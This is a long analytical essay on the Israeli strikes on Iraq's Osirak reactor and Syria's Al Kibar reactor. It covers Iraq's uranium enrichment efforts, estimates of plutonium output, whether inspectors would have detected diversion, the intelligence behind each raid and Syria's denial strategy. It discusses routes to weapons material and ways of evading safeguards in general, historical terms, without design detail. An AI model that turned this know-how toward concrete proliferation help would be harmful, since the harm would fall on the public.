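Iraq reviewed the available methods of uranium enrichment in the second half of 1981 and ranked electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS, first. EMIS gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more, so that the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the technology. It suited Iraq, which had inexperienced engineers and expected other governments to be watching its purchases. Iraq could read about it in the open literature and build the prototypes itself, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and the machines had no fast-moving parts. Iraq knew that the method was also expensive, needed a lot of labour and wasted uranium.

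Iraq's second choice was gaseous diffusion, which had needed forty-four acres at Oak Ridge. It rejected gas centrifuges as too difficult. So the raid did push Iraq away from a reactor that France was going to hand over complete and towards methods it had to master alone.

Progress was slow, partly because of how Saddam governed. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks) describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming each other for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency. This backfired when Saddam put that agency's head, Hussein Kamel, in charge of the whole programme.

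Iraq did not hire a Yugoslav firm to build its first electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, until 1987, six years after the raid. The plant was meant to produce 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, so Iraq evidently thought it could make a bomb with less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. In late 1987 it decided to build a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres to the north-west, using only Iraqi workers.

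Both plants would have produced far more if Iraq had fed them slightly enriched uranium. An EMIS machine has to charge and steer every atom that goes through it, and nearly all the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-238 rather than the uranium-235 Iraq wanted. Feed containing 2.5 per cent uranium-235 has about three and a half times as much of it as natural uranium. If output rose in proportion, 15 kilograms a year would become about 53. Iraq's own estimates were between 40 and 50. Iraq worked on so many methods at once because it wanted diffusion, and later a chemical process, mainly to make feed for EMIS.

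Neither gaseous diffusion nor chemical enrichment got that far. The diffusion group made a barrier that measurably separated uranium isotopes, but it could not copy the compressors and stopped work in 1989. The chemical group ran laboratory experiments and planned small pilot plants. Iraq also tried to buy slightly enriched uranium abroad, including from Brazil, but inspectors concluded that it had failed.

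The centrifuge programme started late but did better. In August 1987 the diffusion group, under Mahdi Obeidi, moved to a site on the northern edge of Baghdad and began working on centrifuges. Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and gave the group access to German businessmen, who brought in German centrifuge experts. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and equipment to make more. It planned a plant with 1,000 centrifuges that would make 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, and Jafar expected the plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994.

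Iraq also continued some work on the plutonium route. Talks with France about rebuilding Osirak broke down, and in 1984 or 1985 Iraq began designing its own reactor, called Project 182. The 40-megawatt design used natural uranium and heavy water. By the rule of thumb for such reactors, running it at full power for 300 days a year would have produced about 10.8 kilograms of plutonium annually, more than one significant quantity. But Iraqi research on making heavy water had not gone beyond reading and small laboratory tests, and the project lapsed in mid-1988 because EMIS had priority for staff and funding.

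Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided to build nuclear weapons only in 1988, and planned to have the first in the summer of 1991. It said it made the decision because it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. The 1988 date seems to contradict Braut-Hegghammer, who dates the start of the weapons programme to September 1981. The two dates probably refer to different decisions, the first to make bomb material and the second to make the bomb itself.

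### The crash plan of 1990

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it still had no bomb material of its own. Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule, and Albright reports that it would not have produced its first 15 kilograms before 1992 with slightly enriched feed, or before 1993 with natural uranium. The IAEA thought it reasonable to suppose that Iraq could not have had a weapon made from its own uranium before late 1992.

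Two weeks into the invasion, the Iraqi leadership ordered scientists to take the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA had been checking for years, extract the uranium, enrich some of it further and build one weapon within six months. According to Reiter, the plan called for about 50 centrifuges to enrich some 14 kilograms of uranium from 80 to 93 per cent. Iraq would then add the 12 kilograms or so of 93 per cent uranium that France had delivered in 1980, which the Israeli bombs had missed and which would have supplied nearly half of the material for the weapon. The two batches together contained about 22 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly less than a significant quantity even before any losses.

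France had tried to keep the fuel from being used in a weapon. In July 1980 an official in Paris told American diplomats in strict secrecy that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, which would make it "not usable as a weapons material", The Independent reports. The Iraqis did not know. Irradiated fuel is dangerous to handle and has to go through shielded cells, but the radioactivity from a short irradiation fades, and by 1990 the fuel had been in Iraq for ten years. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in April 1991 Iraq had only about 12.6 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh fuel and another 35.6 kilograms in irradiated fuel that was not readily usable. The crash plan therefore needed some of the irradiated material.

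The coalition's bombing stopped the work in January 1991, when it was already several months behind schedule. Albright thinks that Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before the summer or the end of that year, and that a warhead small enough for a missile would have taken much longer. The design nearing completion was about 120 centimetres across, but a warhead had to be 70 to 80 centimetres across to fit Iraq's missile. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, American intelligence at the time estimated that Iraq could build a device in six months to a year if it had highly enriched uranium. Other estimates are more cautious, because Iraq had not yet solved several problems, including how to shape the explosives around the core and how to make the uranium into bomb parts.

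Claims that Iraq was a year from a bomb in 1990 generally refer to this plan. Betts writes that if Saddam had waited another year, he might have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait. But the invasion led to the crash plan. The IAEA concluded that the plan was separate from Iraq's long-term programme, because Iraq started adapting a missile for it only in August or September 1990, much too late if Iraq had always meant to use the fuel. Without the war, Iraq would probably have carried on with Tarmiya and the centrifuges. Both the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* and Braut-Hegghammer estimate that this would probably have produced a bomb in the mid-1990s.

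Foreign governments did not discover the crash plan for five years. After Kamel defected in August 1995, Iraq had no hope of keeping his secrets, so it invited the IAEA to Baghdad and handed over more than half a million pages it had hidden.

### How much plutonium Osirak could have made

What Iraq did after 1981 should be compared with what it might have done with a working reactor. As a rule of thumb, a reactor produces about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. France sold Osirak as a 70-megawatt reactor. At that power all year, it would produce 70 × 365 × 0.9 grams, or about 23 kilograms. A heavy-water tank attached to the reactor would have limited it to 40 megawatts, or about 13 kilograms a year.

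Both numbers are far too high for the reactor as France designed it, because the rule is for natural uranium and only 7 per cent of Osirak's fuel was uranium-238. The Arms Control Association gives the fuel load as 12 kilograms, which would have contained about 840 grams of uranium-238. Converting all of it to plutonium would have yielded only about a tenth of a significant quantity, and in practice most of it would have remained unconverted.

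Reiter describes how Iraq could have added the natural or depleted uranium it needed to produce useful amounts of plutonium. Operators could have replaced some of the parts that reflect neutrons back into the core with 15 to 20 uranium elements, and packed more uranium around the outside as a blanket. They could also have put uranium in the experimental hall under the reactor, though this would have been less efficient. Each atom that splits releases two or three neutrons, and one of them has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. The ordinary water in Osirak's pool would have absorbed some of the rest. The output therefore depended on how much uranium Iraq added and how many spare neutrons reached it, and the published estimates vary enormously.

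| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | One warhead's worth in 10 to 30 years | 10 to 30 years |
| CIA, 1983, without a blanket | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French estimate | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli estimate | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, 1983, with a blanket | 10 kg | About 10 months |
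| Jeremy Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | About 4 months |

Every figure in the last column except the first comes from dividing the IAEA's 8 kilograms by the annual figure. An IAEA official separately estimated one bomb's worth every four years, which agrees with the Iraqi number. Reiter considers Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued, but Tamsett's figure of 25 kilograms is almost certainly wrong. It is roughly what Osirak would produce if it were a natural-uranium reactor running at 70 megawatts all year. The CIA's 10 kilograms is physically reasonable, since it is somewhat below the 13 that the rule gives at 40 megawatts. The CIA added that it would be difficult for Iraq to build a blanket without the French or the IAEA noticing.

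The range from 1 to 10 kilograms therefore reflects less disagreement about physics than it appears to. The low figures mostly assume that Iraq would cheat a little, and the high ones that it would cheat as much as possible. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who visited the ruins, went too far when he told Dawn that the Iraqis "couldn't have been developing a nuclear weapon at Osirak". Iraq's own scientists thought they could get 2 kilograms a year. Obeidi, who worked with them, doubted it would be so easy, and recalled that flaws in the reactor's aluminium pipes would eventually have cost about $25 million to repair.

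### Whether anyone would have noticed

Reiter's argument rests more on detection than on physics. France had the right to keep technicians at the reactor until 1989, and they filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors would have come every two to four weeks, and the agency would probably have installed cameras in the reactor hall before start-up. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. Each rod was a metre long and weighed up to 20 kilograms, so if half of those movements were insertions, Iraq would have inserted 600 rods, or up to 12 tonnes of uranium. The reactor would also have burned more fuel than its research needed. France supplied the fuel, so it would have noticed the extra demand and could have ended the scheme by refusing to send more.

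Khadduri calls the idea of secretly obtaining plutonium from Osirak "delusional". Hamza has argued both sides. In 1998 he and Albright wrote that the Iraqis had expected to evade inspectors by moving uranium between visits, but in 2003 he conceded that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor". Elsewhere he said that "Israel made a mistake", because Saddam had planned to divert plutonium slowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judges that this plan might have escaped detection but would probably have taken well over ten years.

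Supporters of the raid doubt these safeguards. A writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the inspections worthless because a government could veto inspectors it disliked, and Soviet and Hungarian officials carried out all the inspections in Iraq. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for months in 1980, after the Iranian air raid, and could have found another excuse to do so. It could also have blacked out the site on the pretext of the war, making the cameras useless. Reiter replies that French technicians would still have been there, as some were in 1980, and that Iraq could not run the reactor without foreign help.

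Later events are a better argument for the defence. The IAEA kept inspecting Iraq between 1981 and 1991 and missed nearly everything. Iraq did its chemical enrichment work at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors checked the reactor fuel, and also had electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) equipment there. After the Gulf War it removed and hid that equipment, and it kept lying about other sites even after admitting to the programme, according to an IAEA account reproduced by FAS. Betts makes a similar point about air power. In 1991 the coalition bombed every Iraqi nuclear site it knew of, and inspectors then found a huge infrastructure that Western intelligence had not known about.

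This shows that Iraq was good at deceiving inspectors, but not that the inspectors would have missed plutonium production at Osirak. The work they missed was in undeclared buildings that they did not enter, whereas the reactor was a declared site full of French engineers. Inspections of Iraq's declared material seem to have worked for a long time. Iraq had enough highly enriched uranium to be worth diverting from 1980 onwards, and it left the material alone for ten years.

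In August 1990, Iraq ordered its scientists to take its highly enriched reactor fuel for a bomb. France's right to station technicians at Osirak would have expired in 1989. If the reactor had still been standing, the crash plan might have had irradiated uranium to draw on, and perhaps more highly enriched fuel. How much more depends on whether France would have replaced the weapons-grade fuel with Caramel, its low-enriched substitute, and nobody knows whether it would have. In December 1981, France did decide that any rebuilt reactor would run only on Caramel. Some writers credit the raid for that decision, while Reiter thinks President Mitterrand might have insisted on it anyway.

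### Faster or slower than without the raid

Betts calls the destruction of the reactor "practically superfluous" because, he says, Iraq would also have needed a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium for a bomb and had made no move to build one. This is his weakest argument, because Iraq did not need a reprocessing plant until the reactor had produced something to reprocess, and it could have built one in the meantime. Iraq had bought hot cells from Italy, and Albright found that it kept trying to learn how to separate plutonium even after it had given priority to enrichment.

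Betts is more convincing when he says that Iraq did not need a reactor to get a bomb. Tamsett argues that the raid succeeded because it forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which Iraq could not do in time. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, partly agreed with him. It concluded that the loss of the reactor "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2005). Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association, whom Shepard quotes among the critics, also accepts that the attack delayed Iraq, but thinks it strengthened Iraq's determination.

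Reiter argues that there was no plutonium programme for the raid to delay, since Iraq would have been caught. He adds that Iraq could not have had a bomb by 1991 with any material, because its scientists had not yet worked out how to build one. This second claim is weaker than it looks, because Iraq timed its work on the weapon to match its expected supply of uranium, and made its formal decision in 1988 because it expected that supply. If it had had plutonium by the mid-1980s, it might well have started earlier. Hamza claims that without the raid Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990, but he assumes that a much smaller staff would have solved the same problems sooner.

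How long the raid delayed Iraq's programme depends heavily on whether anyone would have noticed Iraq cheating. If Osirak had started up in late 1981 and nobody had noticed, Iraq would have had roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1983 at the French estimate of 4 kilograms a year, by late 1985 at the Iraqi estimate, or by 1989 at the CIA's lower figure. Iraq would still have had to separate the plutonium and make a weapon, but on any of these dates it would have had bomb material several years before Tarmiya could have produced any. If the French had noticed after the first few months, Iraq would have had almost nothing. Since a large diversion would have been hard to hide and a small one would have been slow, the delay was probably shorter than the raid's defenders claim, though it could still have been several years.

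Iraq might also have started a secret enrichment programme without the raid, if inspections had blocked Saddam's path to a bomb at Osirak. He had wanted a bomb since the 1970s, the Iranian revolution had made him want it more, and from 1980 he was fighting Iran. Reiter accepts this but thinks the programme would probably have started later than 1981. The US State Department's intelligence branch wrote in August 1981 that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in eventually acquiring a nuclear weapon.

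No document could show what Saddam would have done in 1985 with a working reactor and a French team living beside it. The people who knew him best, such as Jafar, Hamza, Obeidi and Kamel, disagreed with one another, and each had a stake in which account was believed. Braut-Hegghammer herself treats Iraq as a special case and, according to *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011), warns against using it to predict the effect of an attack on another country.

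The strongest version of the defence, Pollack's, also depends on Saddam invading Kuwait and losing the war that followed, which Israel could not have foreseen. By 1990 Iraq was enriching uranium in secret, with no French technicians to send daily reports and no foreign supplier able to shut the work down. The programme ended because of that war. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that if Saddam had not invaded, he would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s.

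## The strike on Al Kibar in September 2007

Unlike Iraq, Syria built its reactor in secret, in a disguised building in a desert canyon. Construction started in about 2001, and the disguise worked until the spring of 2007, when Israel and the United States obtained photographs of the inside.

### A reactor behind false walls

In April 2008 senior American officials told reporters how their agencies had found the reactor (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). They said that since 2001 the agencies had picked up signs of contact between North Korean nuclear organisations and high-ranking Syrians, which they later traced back to about 1997. By 2003 the agencies judged that this contact was probably nuclear. In 2005 they heard of a joint project somewhere around Deir ez-Zor, searched satellite images of the region and found a large unidentified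 building near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already finished, and they could see no heavy power supply, ventilation or cooling system.

Syria had worked hard to hide the reactor. Once the reactor hall was up, builders added thin curtain walls and a light roof, which hid an outline very like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The canyon and an earth bank blocked the view from the ground. Water from the river went to an underground tank. According to Oleson's *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (2019), which draws on books and press reports, Syria also put no guards or anti-aircraft missiles around the site. Defences would have drawn attention to the building, but without them it had no protection once somebody recognised it.

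Israel was late to suspect that Syria had a nuclear programme. The discovery in December 2003 that Libya had one surprised Israel's intelligence chiefs, and two months later Mossad's analysts suggested that Syria might too. Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, doubted it. Oleson also repeats a report that America's National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between North Korea and Al Kibar in the spring of 2004. That is hard to reconcile with the American officials' statement that in 2005 they still did not know the site's exact location.

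According to the Israeli military's own chronology, which Defense News reported in 2018, Israel learned in late 2004 of foreign nuclear experts in Syria, had "substantial evidence" of a reactor by January 2006 and found suspicious buildings near Deir ez-Zor that April. The chronology may slightly overstate what the military knew, because by Oleson's account military intelligence was still asking Mossad in mid-2006 to confirm or rule out a Syrian programme.

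Mossad got its proof in early March 2007, when its agents entered the Vienna residence of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, and copied his computer's hard drive. Some reports put the break-in in London. The drive held almost three dozen photographs of the building at different stages of construction. Another picture showed Othman beside Chon Chibu, who ran the fuel plant at Yongbyon. The American officials would not say where their own photographs came from, but they had matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images of the building.

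Dagan took the pictures to Washington in April. Four years earlier the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and President Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure". They set up a team to argue against the reactor theory, and it concluded that the building was either a reactor or a fake one.

### What North Korea supplied

Al Kibar was a graphite-moderated reactor cooled by carbon dioxide. The design suits a country that cannot enrich uranium, because graphite slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The American officials said that only North Korea had built one in the previous 35 years. The tubes for fuel and control rods were laid out much as they are at Yongbyon. Senior people from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began, and in 2002 North Korean officials were buying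 equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site. North Korea sent a cargo in 2006, probably to Al Kibar. The officials thought that North Korea helped Syria for cash, and rejected the idea that it was making plutonium for itself on Syrian soil.

A reporter at the briefing objected that the reactor was essentially the British Calder Hall design, which had been public for decades, so Syria might have built it without North Korean help. The officials admitted that when Israel struck, they had only medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build the reactor. They became more confident afterwards, when a high-level North Korean delegation arrived and North Korean advisers probably helped to assess the damage.

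The 2026 inspections have added little about the North Korean connection. Rafael Grossi said he had no mandate to pursue it, according to Zappei and Colborne. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, complained that the IAEA had not supplied the missing information about the connection, according to Boursorama's *L'AIEA affirme que la Syrie d'Assad était sur le point d'achever un* (2026). Inspectors did find the plant where Syria had made the fuel.

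### How close it was

American analysts saw the pipeline and pump house finished in early August 2007. They expected no more visible work after that and thought Syria could start the reactor at any time, though it would probably want to test it for weeks or months first. The Israeli military expected the reactor to start at the end of the year. The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026) reports Grossi as saying that only the fuel remained to be loaded, which fits both estimates.

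The fuel may have been ready too. The IAEA estimated in 2011 that the core had 843 fuel channels. In 2026 inspectors found 55 tonnes of finished rods, or about 65 kilograms per channel. A full load for the Yongbyon reactor is roughly 50 tonnes, so the Syrian rods look like a complete first load.

By the usual rule of thumb, 300 full-power days a year at 25 megawatts would have produced about 6.75 kilograms of plutonium. Michael Hayden, then the director of the CIA, said in 2008 that the reactor could have produced enough for one or two weapons a year. Garwin and Charpak assume 6 kilograms per weapon, so 6.75 kilograms would have been enough for one. To make two, Syria would have needed a design that used less than 3.4 kilograms per weapon, or would have had to run the reactor harder. The IAEA thought the reactor's power might have been higher than 25 megawatts. At 30 megawatts, the same formula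 gives 8.1 kilograms, enough for two weapons at the US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kilograms each.

In September 2007 a Syrian bomb was well over a year away, and probably several years. At 22.5 grams of plutonium a day, the reactor would have needed about nine months at full power to make 6 kilograms. Syria would then have had to let the fuel cool and extract the plutonium, and nobody had found a plant where it could do that. Israel had a much shorter deadline because it wanted to strike before the reactor was loaded with fuel.

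### Why Bush would not bomb it

Israel first asked the United States to carry out the strike. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, Bush describes three options. American aircraft could bomb the building. A covert team could blow it up, which the CIA and the military thought too risky. Or Washington could share the intelligence with its allies and demand, under threat of force, that Syria dismantle the reactor while inspectors watched. Bush preferred the third option. Vice-President Cheney argued for bombing, but by his own account no one else in the room supported him.

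Bush feared the reaction to an unannounced attack, but the intelligence mattered at least as much. His agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade, but only low confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. Bush writes that he told Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, that he could not justify an attack on a sovereign state unless his agencies identified a weapons programme.

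"Low confidence" is slightly misleading, because the officials said they did believe the reactor was for weapons, since it could not generate electricity, was poorly suited to research, and had no other purpose they could think of. The phrase referred to how little direct evidence they had. They had found no work on a warhead and no reprocessing plant, and one of them agreed with a reporter that the project "makes no sense without that".

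After the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons, Bush had good reason to ask for more than an inference. But Syria, like Iraq with Osirak, could have left reprocessing until later, so the evidence he wanted might not have existed until it was too late to bomb safely.

### Why Olmert went ahead

Olmert's government considered a Syrian bomb a threat to Israel's existence. Tzipi Livni, the foreign minister in 2007, later said that ministers had concluded Israel could not live with the reactor. The decision was still not automatic, because Olmert's defence minister, Ehud Barak, was reportedly hesitant and the air force had just fought an unsatisfactory war against Hezbollah in Lebanon.

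From Israel's point of view, the American plan had a serious flaw because it began by telling Syria that its reactor had been discovered. Amikam Norkin, who planned the raid as the air force's chief of operations, said the planners all understood that a leak might lead Syria to start the reactor early, after which Israel could not have attacked. A public ultimatum would have carried the same risk, though Syria might instead have given in, or spent months arguing with inspectors while its engineers loaded the fuel. Olmert also had reason to question how credible a threat of force would be from a president who had just declined to use it.

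The case for waiting is that inspectors could have seen the reactor before it was destroyed. In 2011 the IAEA said it regretted that it had not received the information in time and that force had been used first. A visit in the summer of 2007 would have found a nearly complete reactor that Syria had never declared, which is far stronger evidence than inspectors had for the next nineteen years. But Syria would first have had to let them in. After the raid it refused requests for months and then allowed one visit, in June 2008.

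The American officials said Israel neither asked for approval nor received it. They said they had shared intelligence, but not the kind of information that would guide an attack.

### The night of 5 September

Israel published its account of the strike on 21 March 2018, and reports of that account disagree on details. Defense News reports that four F-15s and four F-16s took off at 11.30 p.m. and returned by 2.30 a.m. Heller (2018), in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, reports that eight F-15s took off at 10.30 p.m. and returned four hours later. The mixed force is more likely, since Oleson also reports it. Heller's take-off time fits better with the four-hour mission that both Heller and Defense News describe.

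Defense News puts the explosives at nearly 20 tons. Older accounts give 17, which may be the same amount in metric tonnes. Either is not much more than the sixteen 2,000-pound bombs, about 14.5 tonnes, that Israel had dropped on Osirak. All the aircraft returned, and the American officials said that the central hall collapsed and the building was beyond repair.

It is unclear whether anyone died. Oleson cites a report that ten North Korean engineers were killed and others of up to three dozen dead, but neither Israel's account, as Heller and Defense News report it, nor the American briefing mentions any deaths. The question matters because the deaths of foreign specialists would have given a second government a grievance.

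The reactor may also not have been the only target. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in a legal database kept by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, says that the Israelis jammed an air-defence radar at Tal Abyad, near the Turkish border, then hit it with a guided missile, and that Syria's whole radar network was down throughout the raid. Oleson also mentions the destruction of a radar station, but attributes it to a single report. The CCDCOE entry relies on trade-press articles published within about six months of the raid, when Israel was not commenting on it, and acknowledges that accounts differ. Some jamming is very likely, the missile strike is plausible but unconfirmed, and the failure of the whole network is the least certain of the three claims.

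If the missile strike on the radar did happen, the Al Kibar operation was slightly broader than the Osirak raid, in which Israel left Iraq's air defences alone. The missile strike would still have been a small addition, meant only to get the aircraft in and out. The danger was that Syria might have mistaken it for the start of a large air campaign, since those also begin with attacks on radars and a Syrian commander could not have known that only one more target would follow.

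### A raid that nobody had to notice

General Amos Yadlin flew in the attack on Osirak and headed Israel's military intelligence in 2007. He told Defense News that the hard part in 1981 was reaching the target, and that Iraq had no missiles that could hit Israel. In 2007 he expected the bombing to succeed but feared a war, because Syria "could have launched 100 missiles at us the following morning".

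Israel planned the raid around that fear. The air force commander, Eliezer Shkedy, wrote to the crews that evening that they were to destroy the target, lose no aircraft and keep a "low signature" as far as possible. The action was not to be connected to Israel, "at least in the first stage", to reduce the chance of a wider war. A small force could pass for one of Israel's frequent flights near Syria, and the raid began under cover of an exercise over the Mediterranean. A wrecked Israeli aircraft or a captured pilot would have made it impossible for Syria to pretend that little had happened.

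To protect the surprise, most of the pilots were told the target only a few hours before take-off. The air force also had to prepare for a possible war, in case Syria retaliated, without telling most of its own people why.

After the strike, Israel kept its role secret to leave Assad room for denial. Olmert turned down Bush's suggestion that they announce the operation because, in Bush's words, he did not want to "back Syria into a corner and force Assad to retaliate". Israel's military censor banned the details at home, and for years Israelis spoke of their country's part only "according to foreign sources". Oleson reports that Olmert sent Assad a private message through the Turkish prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, that Israel would not tolerate another reactor but planned no further attack.

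Syria complained about its airspace within hours of the raid, and a week later the Washington Post was writing about a possible nuclear facility. But Israel withheld official confirmation, and that proved enough to avoid Syrian retaliation. The Bush administration cooperated, briefing 22 members of Congress in September and October and otherwise saying nothing for seven months. Its officials later explained that public confirmation might have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate. The Washington Times (2008) reports that leading members of Congress attacked this "veil of secrecy". The administration went public in April 2008 because it thought the danger had passed and wanted to press North Korea for a full account of its nuclear activities.

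Because Israel kept silent, it could not publicly justify the strike, and it gave the IAEA no evidence. Its warning to other governments reached only those that it briefed privately or that believed the newspapers, whereas Begin had announced his doctrine publicly in 1981.

Israel admitted the raid more than ten years later. The military gave no reason for the timing. Heller suggests that Olmert's forthcoming memoir or a wish to warn Iran may have prompted the admission, and the chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, did call the raid a "message to our enemies". An Israeli defence analyst, Amir Oren, told Defense News that officials had concluded that the policy of secrecy was out of date. Israel had been bombing targets in Syria throughout the civil war, so acknowledging one more strike was unlikely to provoke Assad.

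The Israeli military also took credit for keeping a reactor out of the hands of Islamic State, which later captured the area. That benefit was real if Syria's civil war would have gone the same way with the reactor standing, but nobody could have planned for it in 2007.

### The evidence that it was a reactor

Syria cleared the site within seven weeks. It covered the ruins with tarpaulins, removed equipment, and blew up what was left on 10 October. The demolition briefly left the heavy concrete structures inside visible to satellites. The US government said these matched the photographs taken during construction. Still, its case depended on pictures of undisclosed origin, and its last such presentation, on Iraq, had been badly wrong.

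The IAEA therefore made its own assessment, using commercial satellite images, a radar image it had bought, samples from its single visit, and material from member states. Syria said the building was military and connected with missiles. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) tests that claim and several others.

| What Syria said | What the IAEA found |
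|---|---|
| The building was for missiles | Its layout, openings and water supply did not fit that use |
| The pumps fed a civilian water-treatment plant | Pipes ran to the building and back to the river, and Syria connected the plant only after the raid |
| The area lacked enough electricity for a reactor | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and the pumps were working in June 2008 |
| Uranium particles came from Israeli missiles | Their shape and distribution made this improbable |
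| It bought barite, a mineral that improves radiation shielding, for hospitals | Shipping papers said acid filtration, and Syria stopped deliveries after the raid |

The pumps could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It could not be certain because the debris was gone and Syria had not cooperated.

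Some specialists remained unconvinced that the building was a reactor. Yousry Abushady, a former senior IAEA inspector, argued that it was too low to hold a reactor like Yongbyon's, that it had no cooling tower and few supporting buildings, and that bombing a graphite reactor should have scattered far more graphite than inspectors found. The IAEA's report answers part of this argument, since much of the building was below ground and other reactors of the type operate without cooling towers. His point about the graphite was stronger, because the few particles in the samples were too small to show whether the material was pure enough for a reactor.

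Reporters at the American briefing had also raised the missing reprocessing plant and the missing source of uranium. When one asked where the fuel would come from, the officials had no information they could share.

Most of these doubts ended after the Assad government fell. In 2025 the IAEA reported processed uranium particles at one of three sites linked to the reactor, some of them consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). The next summer inspectors saw the excavated cooling system, the uranium metal and the fuel plant. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that they also visited a store holding large quantities of graphite. The 2008 samples may have contained so little because the reactor was unfuelled and Syria had partly dismantled it before burying it.

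The reactor's purpose is still inferred, though from stronger evidence than Bush had. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the IAEA's September 2026 report refers to "planned reprocessing activities", which suggests that Syria intended to extract the plutonium. Nobody has shown that Syria built a reprocessing plant or began to design a weapon.

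## Why Syria stayed silent, and what became of its nuclear work

Syria was the first government to report the raid and gave several contradictory accounts of it over the next few weeks, but it kept silent about the reactor.

Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* traces Syria's changing accounts of the strike. On 6 September 2007 the state news agency reported that Syria had driven off Israeli aircraft, which had dropped munitions in a desert area without causing injuries or damage. About three weeks later Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that Israel had bombed an unused military building and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Syria's ambassador to the United Nations, Bashar Ja'afari, insisted that Israel had bombed nothing and that anti-aircraft fire had forced its pilots to drop their munitions and fuel tanks. In later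 years Assad's government called the site a conventional military base, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Syria's actions did not fit any of these accounts. Syria demolished the ruins within about two weeks of Assad's interview, which an unused building would not have required.

Ynet describes only Israeli preparations for war. During the summer of 2007 Israel's ground forces trained for a war with Syria, but only in battalions and brigades, because larger exercises might have alerted Damascus. Only a few senior officers knew the reason. Syria spoke of retaliating but never did.

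### How Israel expected denial to work

Israel's planners expected Assad to prefer a cover-up to a war because Syria had broken its treaty promise to declare its nuclear sites to the IAEA by keeping this one secret. If Israel announced that it had destroyed a secret reactor, Assad would face inspectors' questions and public humiliation, and many Syrians would expect him to respond. If Israel said nothing, he could tell them that their air defences had chased the intruders away, and he would not have to retaliate or explain the breach.

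Israel's silence also made retaliation riskier for Assad. Firing missiles at Israel over a supposedly empty building would have suggested that the building had mattered, and brought on the exposure he was trying to avoid.

This plan did not require the attack to stay secret. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said on television that he had been briefed on it. About a month after the raid, the Israeli censor let newspapers report that Israel had struck a target in Syria, without naming it. Olmert flew to Moscow in October to brief Vladimir Putin. By then many people knew about the attack, but Israel had made no official statement that Assad would have had to answer.

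The Americans nearly went public. Vice-President Cheney wanted to publicise North Korea's part in the project, but Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, was negotiating with North Korea over its own nuclear programme and urged him to respect Olmert's request for silence. Israel wanted to leave Assad room for denial, and this also depended on the American interest in those negotiations, which had little to do with Syria.

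### Other reasons for Syria's restraint

All of this shows what Israel expected, which is weak evidence of what Assad was thinking. Other explanations have to account for why Syria did not attack Israel and why it complained surprisingly little.

Military weakness is a good explanation for why Syria did not retaliate. Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, but Israel would have replied with far more force, and Syria's air defences had just failed to stop a handful of aircraft. This would have been true whatever Israel said in public. Later events support this explanation. By 2018, Heller reports, Israel had carried out well over 100 air strikes in Syria during the civil war. Syria sometimes fired at the aircraft, and shot one down in February 2018, but it did not respond with a serious attack on Israel. Nor did it retaliate when Israel admitted the 2007 raid. The comparison is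 imperfect, because by then the Syrian army had been fighting at home for seven years and had little to spare.

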